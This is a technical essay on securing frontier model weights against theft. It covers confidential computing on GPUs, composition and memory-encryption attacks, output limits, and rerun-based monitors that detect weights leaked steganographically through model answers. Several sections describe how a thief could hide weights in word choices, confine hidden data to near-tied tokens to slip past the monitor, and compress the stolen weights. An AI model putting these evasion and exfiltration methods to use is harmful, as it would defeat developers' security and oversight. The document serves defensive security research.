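An accelerator runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, which multiply matrices, add numbers or copy data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) built a simplified 36-layer model that needed about 181 kernel launches to produce each token. The host normally chooses which kernels run, in which order and on which data, and checking each kernel's signature does not restrict that choice.

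Suppose one approved kernel multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by an input, and another sends results to the host. A compromised host could supply the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The accelerator would then compute

*WI* = *W*

and send the weights to the host as a result. Both kernels would have worked exactly as designed. The draft standard calls this a composition attack. HSMs have had the same weakness, as the PKCS#11 research showed, but an accelerator runs far more commands.

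One remedy in the draft is to have the accelerator's firmware check the whole sequence of operations. The model for this is a research design from Huawei, which Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) presented in *ASCEND-CC*. It trusts only the accelerator and treats everything on the host as hostile. A later version, which Dhar, Thorens and colleagues describe in *GUARDAIN*, works as follows:

1. The developer sends the weights, and the user sends the query, each encrypted for the accelerator over a separate channel.
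2. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it is about to use.
3. The firmware checks that the list of operations is the one the model needs, in the right order, with no extra copying steps.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights and the query and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer and only then lets the host read that memory again.

With a fixed sequence, the host has no opportunity to insert an identity matrix, because each layer's input comes from the previous layer.

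The team built this by changing the firmware of an existing chip, the Ascend 910A. The chip's small built-in HSM served as the root of trust. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the protections slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.028 percent and a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91 percent. Training a small language model took 0.16 percent longer. These results suggest that an accelerator can do without a trusted host with very little slowdown, but the models tested were far smaller than frontier models. The researchers also excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use, and assumed that the accelerator was physically secure.

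The draft's other remedy is to merge many operations into one large "fused" kernel, which leaves the host far fewer kernels to rearrange. The developer verifies that the fused kernel cannot leak data, alone or in combination with other approved kernels. This approach needs no help from the chip maker, though it could make the developer's software more complicated.

Both remedies suit a finished model that repeats the same calculation for every token. Research is harder to accommodate, because an interpretability experiment may need a sequence of calculations that nobody has run before. The draft bans interactive coding next to the weights, so researchers would have to submit each program for testing and signing before running it. The task force lists the practicality of either remedy for training, fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question.

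### How Nvidia's confidential computing works

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a confidential computing mode that developers can use now. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's Intel or AMD processor encrypts. The developer's software runs inside the virtual machine, obtains the key to the weights through attested release, and passes the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory. Blackwell GPUs in the same server also encrypt the traffic between them.

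*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studied the security of this arrangement. The virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. A flaw in the Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose the weights even if Nvidia's chip works perfectly. Huawei's design avoids this risk, and the draft SL5 standard criticises Blackwell for it.

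Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who may control the host's operating system and startup firmware, and who may intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as cutting open the chip package to probe its memory or internal wiring.

This exclusion matters because the weights are probably unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted there, but Jain and colleagues write that the GPU restricts access to the memory and stores the contents as plain data. Jain and colleagues are more likely to be right, because Nvidia would have less reason to exclude probing attacks if the memory were encrypted. Asad and Grunseid also say they measured only speed and took the security as given.

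According to Jain and colleagues, the largest group of GPUs that confidential mode can protect is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and Nvidia does not encrypt the network between racks. One unprotected machine in a larger deployment is enough to defeat the protection. GPUs in confidential mode also cannot use the fast method for sending data directly to another server, so a model that runs across several servers has to send data through slower encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds.

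### What confidential mode costs in speed

Most published tests find small performance losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports 4 to 8 percent lower throughput on Nvidia's H100, with the loss shrinking as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for an 8-billion-parameter model on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) finds a fairly steady loss across two model sizes, although the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

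Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed figures for recent hardware. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead. But they ran each pair of tests on the same machine, changing only whether confidential mode was on. The table shows their results on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Setup | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
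|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34–39% less throughput |
| 1 GPU, modified software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Median 1.2% less, worst case 6.5% |
| 4 GPUs, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% less |
| 8 GPUs, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% less |
| 8 GPUs, modified software, short answers | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 14% less |
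| 8 GPUs, training | In-house model, 41 billion | 13% more time per step |

Much of the cost comes from commands. In confidential mode the host has to encrypt each command to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds. If the host sends *n* commands for each token, the extra time per token is roughly

*n* × 12 μs.

In one test with standard software, the host sent about 185 commands for each token. The formula predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Operators can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole series of commands once and having the GPU replay it. The other large delay on a single GPU occurs because standard software makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the host. A small software change lets the GPU keep working in the meantime.

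When a model runs on several GPUs, they also have to encrypt the partial results they exchange, which slows their links by about 10 to 18 percent. The delay is most noticeable while the GPUs read a long prompt and matters less while they generate a long answer. Running the MiniMax model on four GPUs instead of eight leaves fewer chips to guard, and it halved the slowdown while still giving 94 percent of the throughput.

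Confidential mode makes loading the weights much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from host to GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in this mode, compared with about 52 normally. Eight GPUs loading a 1 TB model in parallel would take between 12 and 36 seconds. That is acceptable at startup, but the transfers are too slow to fetch weights for each token.

Engineers also lose some tools. Nvidia turns off detailed performance recording in confidential mode because it could leak protected data. HSMs have similar restrictions, but their software doesn't need the frequent speed improvements that AI software does.

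On this evidence, the slowdown from confidential mode is not a good reason to leave it off for most inference. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at 10 to 20 percent, but they cite measurements from 2024 and 2025. There are larger doubts about what the mode protects against.

### Attacks on encrypted server memory

Nvidia's arrangement depends on the memory encryption in Intel and AMD processors. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three ways to defeat it with cheap equipment.

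| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A device costing about $50, fitted to a server with DDR4 memory | Access to memory protected by Intel's SGX, and false attestations from AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | A device costing under $1,000, fitted to a server with DDR4 memory | The key with which an Intel SGX processor signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | A device costing under $1,000, fitted to a server with the newer DDR5 memory, plus administrator control of the server | Attestation keys from Intel machines, and signing keys from virtual machines protected by AMD |

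TEE.fail, a paper from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that forged Intel attestations could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. An AI workload could run without protection while its owner received apparent proof that it was protected.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks on the physical memory connection are outside the scope of these products. AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's threat model builds on the assumptions behind the processors' protections, so it has the same gap.

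The attacks are possible partly because the processors protect so much memory. Intel's first SGX processors protected only about 128 megabytes, and could detect if someone altered the contents or put back an old version. To cover hundreds of gigabytes, Intel's later server processors use a lighter form of encryption without these checks. It always produces the same encrypted data from the same content at the same address, and all three attacks depend on this kind of encryption. An HSM can use stronger protection because it has so little data to protect.

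A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than access to one server's memory. An attacker can use it to certify any machine as genuine and protected, and a developer's key service might then release the key to the weights. The attacker could extract the attestation key from a processor they bought, without entering the developer's data centre. Developers can reduce this risk by having the key service accept only machines they own and guard, instead of every genuine processor of the right type. The attacker would then need physical access to one of those machines.

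A data-centre GPU's memory is harder to probe than a server's ordinary memory. Ordinary memory sits in removable modules, while the GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker has to open the package without destroying it. This would probably stop a dishonest technician, but a state that wanted the weights enough could afford the equipment and would have time to practise on its own chips.

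Running the model on the main processor alone avoids unencrypted GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters this way and found that the protections reduced throughput by less than 10 percent. They concluded in September 2025 that main processors could be more secure than GPUs for some uses. TEE.fail weakened that argument the following month, at least where an attacker has physical access to the server.

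### Scrambling the weights in a GPU's memory

If an attacker may be able to read the GPU's memory, the developer can try to make its contents hard to interpret. Software normally stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. Jain and colleagues' system, CloakLM, loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across the memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also fills the connection between host and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

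The model runs normally because the GPU keeps a table showing where each page is. The researchers found no measurable delay in producing tokens. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the operator can repeat it every thousand or so steps to hinder an attacker who watches for a long time. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time.

To test CloakLM, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried to rebuild the model by trying different arrangements of its pieces. They rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild 64 MB in that time with it. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The researchers also simulated an attacker listening to the connection while a small image classifier loaded. The attacker's copy was about 90 percent accurate without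 CloakLM, but when CloakLM was used it was no better than guessing.

These results apply to particular attacks. The tests used L40S GPUs, which are less powerful than the chips used for frontier models, and language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The attacker in the memory test tried arrangements mostly at random. A better attacker might use statistical patterns in the weights to decide which pages belong together. A 1 TB model has about half a million pages to arrange, but the thief has all of them unencrypted and can work on them for years.

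CloakLM also assumes that the host is trustworthy, because anyone who controls the host can read the table of page locations. Confidential computing assumes the host is untrustworthy, so the two could complement each other. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to make the weights secret. CloakLM could deter a neighbouring customer in a shared data centre, but it gives little assurance against the SL5 attacker.

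### Why a rack of accelerators is hard to seal

HSM makers guard against physical attacks by setting the device in resin or surrounding it with sensors. The obvious next step would be to protect a server or a whole rack the same way.

Heat is the main obstacle. Asad and Grunseid recorded about 730 watts from one B200 GPU while it served a model and 960 watts during training. Eight B200s running at 960 watts produce as much heat as 300 nShield cards, not counting the server's processors. Resin conducts heat poorly, so the server needs air ducts or coolant pipes to remove the heat, and each is an opening in the enclosure.

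Tamper-resistant enclosures can have openings. FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current American standard, suggested putting at least one right-angle bend in a Level 3 module's ventilation holes to stop probes. But a rack needs wide openings for coolant, as well as thick power cables and many network connections. Its designers would have to protect several square metres of surface without letting the building's vibration and temperature changes set off constant false alarms.

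Hardware failures are another difficulty. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and reported 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty GPUs and GPU memory. At that rate, about 9 percent of GPUs would have a fault each year. An enclosure with eight GPUs would have a fault roughly every 16 months, and one with 72 GPUs every eight weeks. Some faults disappear after a restart, and inference may strain the chips less than training. Even so, an operator could not expect a sealed rack to run untouched for years, as an HSM can.

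Staff can avoid exposing the weights during repairs by erasing the memory before they open the enclosure and reloading the weights from an encrypted copy afterwards. The greater risk is that someone adds a hidden device while the enclosure is open. The operator would need two people present for each repair, an inspection of every new part and a reliable way to reseal the enclosure. It could also build in spare GPUs and wait until several had failed before opening the enclosure.

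Erasing the weights quickly seems feasible, since an H100 could probably overwrite its entire memory about as fast as it reads it, in a few hundredths of a second. The enclosure's sensors would have to detect the intruder first, and the chips would need power to finish erasing. An intruder might cut the power and try to preserve what was in memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that cooling memory chips can make their contents survive a reset. A sealed server would therefore need a backup battery that could briefly run its GPUs, and it would have to be much bigger than the one an HSM needs to erase a few keys.

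Until someone builds a tamper-resistant enclosure for AI accelerators, the building has to provide most of the physical protection. The draft SL5 standard puts these machines in hardened rooms with interlocking doors and motion sensors, and requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is inside. Where protected material is in the open, it allows guards up to five minutes to respond to an alarm. The standard also specifies shielded racks, but the shielding is meant to block radio signals that could leak data and wouldn't stop someone with a saw. An HSM that holds a root key is usually switched off, whereas running accelerators always hold readable weights, so the weights would still be readable while guards were on their way.

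### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Two cryptographic methods could in principle remove the need for a sealed enclosure, because no machine would ever hold the weights in readable form.

Secure multi-party computation splits the weights among several servers. Suppose three servers hold matrices *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃, which look random but add up to the real weights *W*. For an input *x*,

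*Wx* = *W*₁*x* + *W*₂*x* + *W*₃*x*,

so each server can do its part of the multiplication alone. This is real secret sharing, like the shares of IANA's wrapping key, and a thief who copies one server learns nothing about *W*. The servers must keep the sum split as well, since *Wx* can give away *W*. Between multiplications, a language model also applies operations that do not split up so neatly. For these the servers have to exchange many messages, and that makes the method slow.

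In 2023, Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that their three-server system took about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. An H100 GPU serving a single user is limited mainly by the time it takes to read the model's weights from memory, which is about 4 milliseconds per token at 2 bytes per weight. PUMA was therefore about 70,000 times slower. Later systems are faster, but they would have to improve by several more orders of magnitude to run a public service. The method also fails if the same intruder controls two of the three servers, so the developer would have to put each server under a separate administrator.

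Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. Most research applying it to language models uses it to hide the user's query from the company that runs the model. NEXUS, a system that Jiawen Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, processed one input to a BERT-based model in 37 seconds using GPUs. BERT is a small language model from 2018, with about 110 million parameters in its basic version. NEXUS doesn't protect against weight theft, because it encrypts only the query and the server can still read the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

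If homomorphic encryption became fast enough, an ordinary HSM could protect a frontier model. Untrusted accelerators would hold the encrypted weights and do all the arithmetic, and the HSM would keep a small key and decrypt only the answers. But the same key would also decrypt the weights, and the HSM could not easily distinguish an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model. A compromised host could submit the weights a little at a time, as if they were answers, and the HSM would decrypt them. To prevent this, the developer would need proof that each item submitted for decryption came from running the model, or a strict limit on how much the HSM may decrypt.

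## Limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights

A frontier model is so large that it is hard to seal in a tamper-resistant box, but its size also makes it slow to steal over a network. Developers can take advantage of this with an output limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The limit helps even after an intruder has taken over the machines and can read the weights, because the intruder still has to get them out.

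Certificate authorities can't protect a signing key by limiting how much data leaves the machine that holds it. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, twice the length of the private key, so a connection that can carry one signature can also carry the whole key. A typical answer from a language model is a few thousand bytes, while the weights take up a terabyte or more.

### RAND's limits in numbers

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an output limit as one way to let researchers run any code on the weights. The server that holds the weights has one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that sends out results at a capped rate, such as 400 KB an hour. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below about 1 percent of the weights' size.

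At 400 KB an hour, 3.5 GB can leave in a year, which is 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. RAND also gives the rate as "about 100 bits per second", which must be a mistake, because 400 KB an hour is about 110 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits.

A thief might settle for a smaller copy with 4 bits per weight, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model's weights might give them dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The table applies this advice to a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight. The last column shows a looser limit that RAND suggests for SL4.

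| What the thief takes | Size | At 400 KB an hour | At 5% of 1 TB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 285 years | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 years |
| One-tenth of the full size, as a safety margin | 100 GB | 28.5 years | 2 years |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The SL4 limit is looser, but it applies to every continuous connection out of the protected area, not just the researchers' server. Hardware has to enforce it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND says that choosing the right percentage needs more research. At 5 percent, a thief who needed only a tenth of the data would have it in two years, when the model might be outdated but could still be dangerous.

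RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. These example limits are too high for the 1 percent rule. One account could take out 12 GB a year, more than 1 percent of a 1 TB model, and 50 accounts could take out 600 GB. Someone who controlled all 50 could take the 4-bit version in five months. A developer that uses quotas therefore also needs a cap on the total, no matter how many accounts an intruder controls.

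### The hardware cap around a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues put the limit at the boundary of the weight enclave, the isolated network segment that holds the weights. The enclave sits inside a larger protected network, which also has no outside connections. Anything the model produces for staff in the larger network must pass through hardware with a fixed maximum speed. An intruder who controls all the software in the enclave can't make that hardware faster, so the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft.

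The draft standard lets each organisation choose its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The approach assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and the draft says that organisations need other controls if this isn't true. RAND also warns that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

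A limit of 400 KB an hour would let out about 67,000 English words in that time. That would be plenty for a few dozen people reading answers, but far too little for thousands of AI agents writing code around the clock. The draft suggests several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The organisation can move systems that handle a lot of data into the enclave. Software in the enclave can remove the long reasoning that many models write before they answer. The best model could write a short plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out.

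Training one model at several sites is harder to do under the cap, because the sites normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media, but calls this speculative.

Compressing the text would also help. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested methods in which the sender and the receiver have copies of the same small language model. The small model predicts each token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction. A token to which the small model gives probability *P* costs about

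−log₂ *P* bits,

so a token with a probability of one half costs a single bit. Earlier work had shrunk Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size this way. Having the large model shorten its answer first brought the total down to between 3 and 4 percent of the original, at the price of some detail. With this method, a 400 KB limit could carry the equivalent of nearly 2 million words an hour. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using the savings to tighten output limits, most of all for the most capable models.

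### Public services need a much wider connection

A service with millions of customers sends out far more than RAND's 400 KB an hour. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes 1 TB of text a day, which is about 100,000 times as much. That seems about right for a large service, since the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's service produced in one day in 2025 would come to roughly 750 GB of English text. An intruder who could send out weights at the assumed rate would have a 1 TB model in a day.

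Spreading the service over many machines doesn't solve the problem. If each of 10,000 servers leaks a different part of the weights, each has to send only 100 MB.

The operator can at least inspect outgoing traffic and block anything that isn't an ordinary answer to a customer. The intruder then has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. For example, wherever "big" and "large" would both fit, a compromised server could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice with a customer account would collect the answers and reconstruct the weights.

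Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how many days such a theft would take:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*).

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression, so *c* is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

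For a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, *M* is 2.88 × 10¹³. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and use up to a tenth of each answer. The table shows their formula's results at these upper limits.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 375 days |
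| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the operator has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the theft each day. In the text-only case, the thief would then succeed in about one in 400 attempts without compression and about two in three with it.

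The estimates assume conditions that favor the thief. Operating 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion would be difficult, and Brown and colleagues concede that their formula ignores the greater risk of discovery when a thief moves faster. But the difference between text and video is so large that it would matter under almost any assumptions. The operator can avoid opening such a high-bandwidth connection by letting only text leave the machines that hold the valuable weights, provided that separate, less valuable models can produce speech and pictures elsewhere.

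### How small a thief can make the weights

A thief can compress a model much further than companies do when they compress one to run it cheaply, because companies need the compressed version to work immediately, while a thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

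After retraining, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The retraining used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of what the developer had used to train the model. After the same retraining, a model that started from random weights scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed file had preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

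A model with 7 billion parameters fared worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference, but 14-fold compression may not work equally well on every model.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, but this is an extrapolation. They measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full tests of what the model could still do.

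At 14-fold compression, a 1 TB model shrinks to about 72 GB, which would take 20 years to send out at 400 KB an hour. RAND's tenfold safety margin is slightly too small to cover this result, but the limit still works. At 160-fold compression, the theft would take less than two years. These figures apply to weights stored at 16 bits. A developer that stores its model at 4 bits per weight has already done much of this compression, so going down to 1.15 bits would shrink the file only about 3.5 times.

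Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by training a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another idea is to rearrange the weights periodically without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model proved much harder.

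Brown and colleagues had more success with a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer made a copy. The watermark survived a short period of further training. It can't stop a theft, but it could show which data centre a stolen copy came from. They did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a way to shrink the hidden channel without limiting how much the service can say to its customers. A language model computes a score *l*ᵢ for each possible token *i*, and the server then picks a token partly at random. The randomness comes from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. In one common method, the server assigns such a number *g*ᵢ to each token and picks the token with the largest

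*l*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ,

where *T* is now a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token.

The operator logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. If the main server output "big" when the seed should have produced "large", the rerun reveals the difference. Rerunning takes several times less compute than generating the answer, because the trusted server already has the full answer and can process all its tokens in parallel.

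The sample of answers to rerun can be small. With 1 TB of traffic a day and 2 KB per answer, a service sends 500 million answers a day. If 1 percent of them carried stolen data, rerunning one answer in 5,000 would pick up about 1,000 of those each day.

However, a rerun doesn't always match the original output exactly, even when nobody has tampered with it. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can vary with how busy they are. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way, and a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in those. If each uncertain token offers a choice of two, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with nearly 17 bits if they could choose freely among 100,000 tokens.

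They tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity without failing the check, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

The paper gives the traffic in this example as "1000Gb" a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but Rinberg and colleagues must mean gigabytes, because at 1000 gigabits a day a 1 TB model would take eight days to leave even without the check. The rate of false alarms is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. If errors occur independently, the higher rate per token would flag almost every honest answer of 500 tokens, while the lower rate would flag about one in 20.

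Compression would also shorten the 200 days to about two weeks, since half a percent of 1 TB is 5 GB a day and a compressed version of the model could be 72 GB. To get all of that data, though, the thief would have to read every customer's answers. A thief who saw only 0.2 percent of the traffic, the share of accounts that Brown and colleagues assume, would receive 10 MB of stolen data a day. RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour allows almost exactly the same amount, and at that rate the 72 GB would take about 20 years. A public service could therefore, in principle, be about as hard to steal from as a researcher's server with a strict output limit.

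This depends on the check being the thief's only obstacle and on data leaving only through the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder can't leak data through other signals, such as the timing of answers, and can't tamper with the log or the trusted server. The trusted server also needs a copy of the weights, so the developer has one more copy to protect.

### Turning small mismatches into an alarm

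*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that the 2025 rule works badly as an alarm that goes off at the first token classified as dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every honest series of 250 answers and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. This tested only one way to use the rule, because the 2025 paper left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

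Their own method accumulates evidence across answers. In simplified form, the monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a certain size, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is a non-negative number that the monitor sets before it reads the answer. For an honest server, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in estimating *q*, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the chance of ever raising a false alarm at no more than 1 percent.

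The tests covered four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The monitor raised no false alarms and typically needed 6 to 14 answers to catch an intruder who didn't know the seed. An intruder who knows the seed can identify the near-ties and hide data only there, which makes detection much harder. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an intruder after about 85 answers when the intruder hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to catch one hiding 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers, because honest reruns of that model produce more large mismatches.

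The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration. An operator that updates its software every few days might have to recalibrate just as often.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even a 72 GB version of the weights would take about 19 trillion tokens, or nearly four months of the DeepSeek service's total output at its 2025 rate. But leaking a 32-byte key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their method doesn't protect small secrets. The key that decrypts the weights is a small secret, so the machines that answer customers should delete it once they have loaded the model, and the encrypted file should also stay behind the output limit.

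### Experts' disagreement and Anthropic's controls

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to it.

Supporters of a limit have the stronger case where little data needs to leave, as with a researcher's server or a model that the developer uses only internally. Even there, the limit causes some inconvenience. RAND notes that developers may need new tools that use less data, and ways to stop researchers from using up their quota by accident. The sceptics have the stronger case on public services, where a cap high enough to serve all customers would also allow the weights to leave within days. Such a service needs to check its answers as well as limit their volume.

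Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 paper. Anthropic introduced the limits in May 2025, in the same security upgrade as two-party authorisation. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, so the claim is probably well informed. The acknowledgements mention practical lessons from implementing the paper's checking method, which suggests at least one organisation has tried it.

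### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can learn something about a model without breaking into any machine. In the simplest case, the model is a classifier that computes a probability *p* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ using

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

A customer who can see *p* gets one linear equation from each query, so *n* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all *n* weights and *b*. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which researchers recovered a classifier of this kind through its public interface.

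A language model is far more complicated, but its last layer is a single multiplication. It turns a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, *h*, into scores for about 100,000 tokens:

*z* = *Eh*.

All the lists of scores therefore lie in a space with only 10,000 dimensions. Someone who collects enough of them can work out that space, and with it the matrix *E*, except for the choice of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues relied on this in their 2024 attack on commercial models.

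With these sizes, *E* contains a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of a trillion-weight model. RAND doubts that even 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, though it warns that this could change. An operator can also make the attack much harder by returning only the chosen tokens, without the scores.

Distillation, which trains another model on the original model's answers, is a more serious problem because it aims to copy what the model can do. A million answers of 500 tokens each would take up a little over 2 GB, much less than even a heavily compressed copy of a large model. Sending them out at 400 KB an hour would take about eight months, and on a public service they would make up about 0.2 percent of one day's traffic.

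RAND also recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model. It says that even at 100 tokens a second, stealing all the weights would probably take months. That greatly understates the time one account would need, which is about 150 years for a 1 TB model at 17 bits per token. At the same speed, however, the account could collect a million answers for distillation in two months.

Operators therefore have to look for suspicious behaviour. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, they monitor for unusual numbers and patterns of queries, both within each account and across all accounts, so that a thief can't escape notice by spreading queries over many accounts. They can then refuse to answer the queries or suspend the accounts. Some ordinary customers also send huge numbers of varied queries, so a patient thief may be hard to tell apart from them.

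Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier research in January 2026, write that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, which is the main consolation for developers.

An experiment from April 2026 suggests how much ability a very small amount of output can pass on. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku, a small Claude model, attempt each problem and then ask the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, so Opus's replies totaled ten bits per problem. Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger Claude model could solve, depending on the problem set.

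Much of the improvement came simply from asking questions. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most sets as it did with Opus's answers, and better on two. Opus's answers added at most about nine percentage points on any set, and the 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. Ten bits per problem therefore transferred little of Opus's knowledge, so a thief would still need to collect many full answers to copy it.

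## Which copies of the weights can be kept offline

A copy of the weights that nobody is running doesn't need a network connection, so the developer can lock it in a safe. Certificate authorities do this with root keys, keeping the device that holds the key disconnected and switched off between signing ceremonies. A developer can also disconnect a model that only its staff use, but has to leave it running. A model that serves the public has to stay running and connected.

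| Copies | Who needs them | What fits from certificate authorities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Nobody, unless other copies fail | Safes, a quorum, witnesses, a second site | Hours or days to restore; recent training may be missing |
| Retired models | A few researchers, now and then | The same, or destruction | Researchers wait for access |
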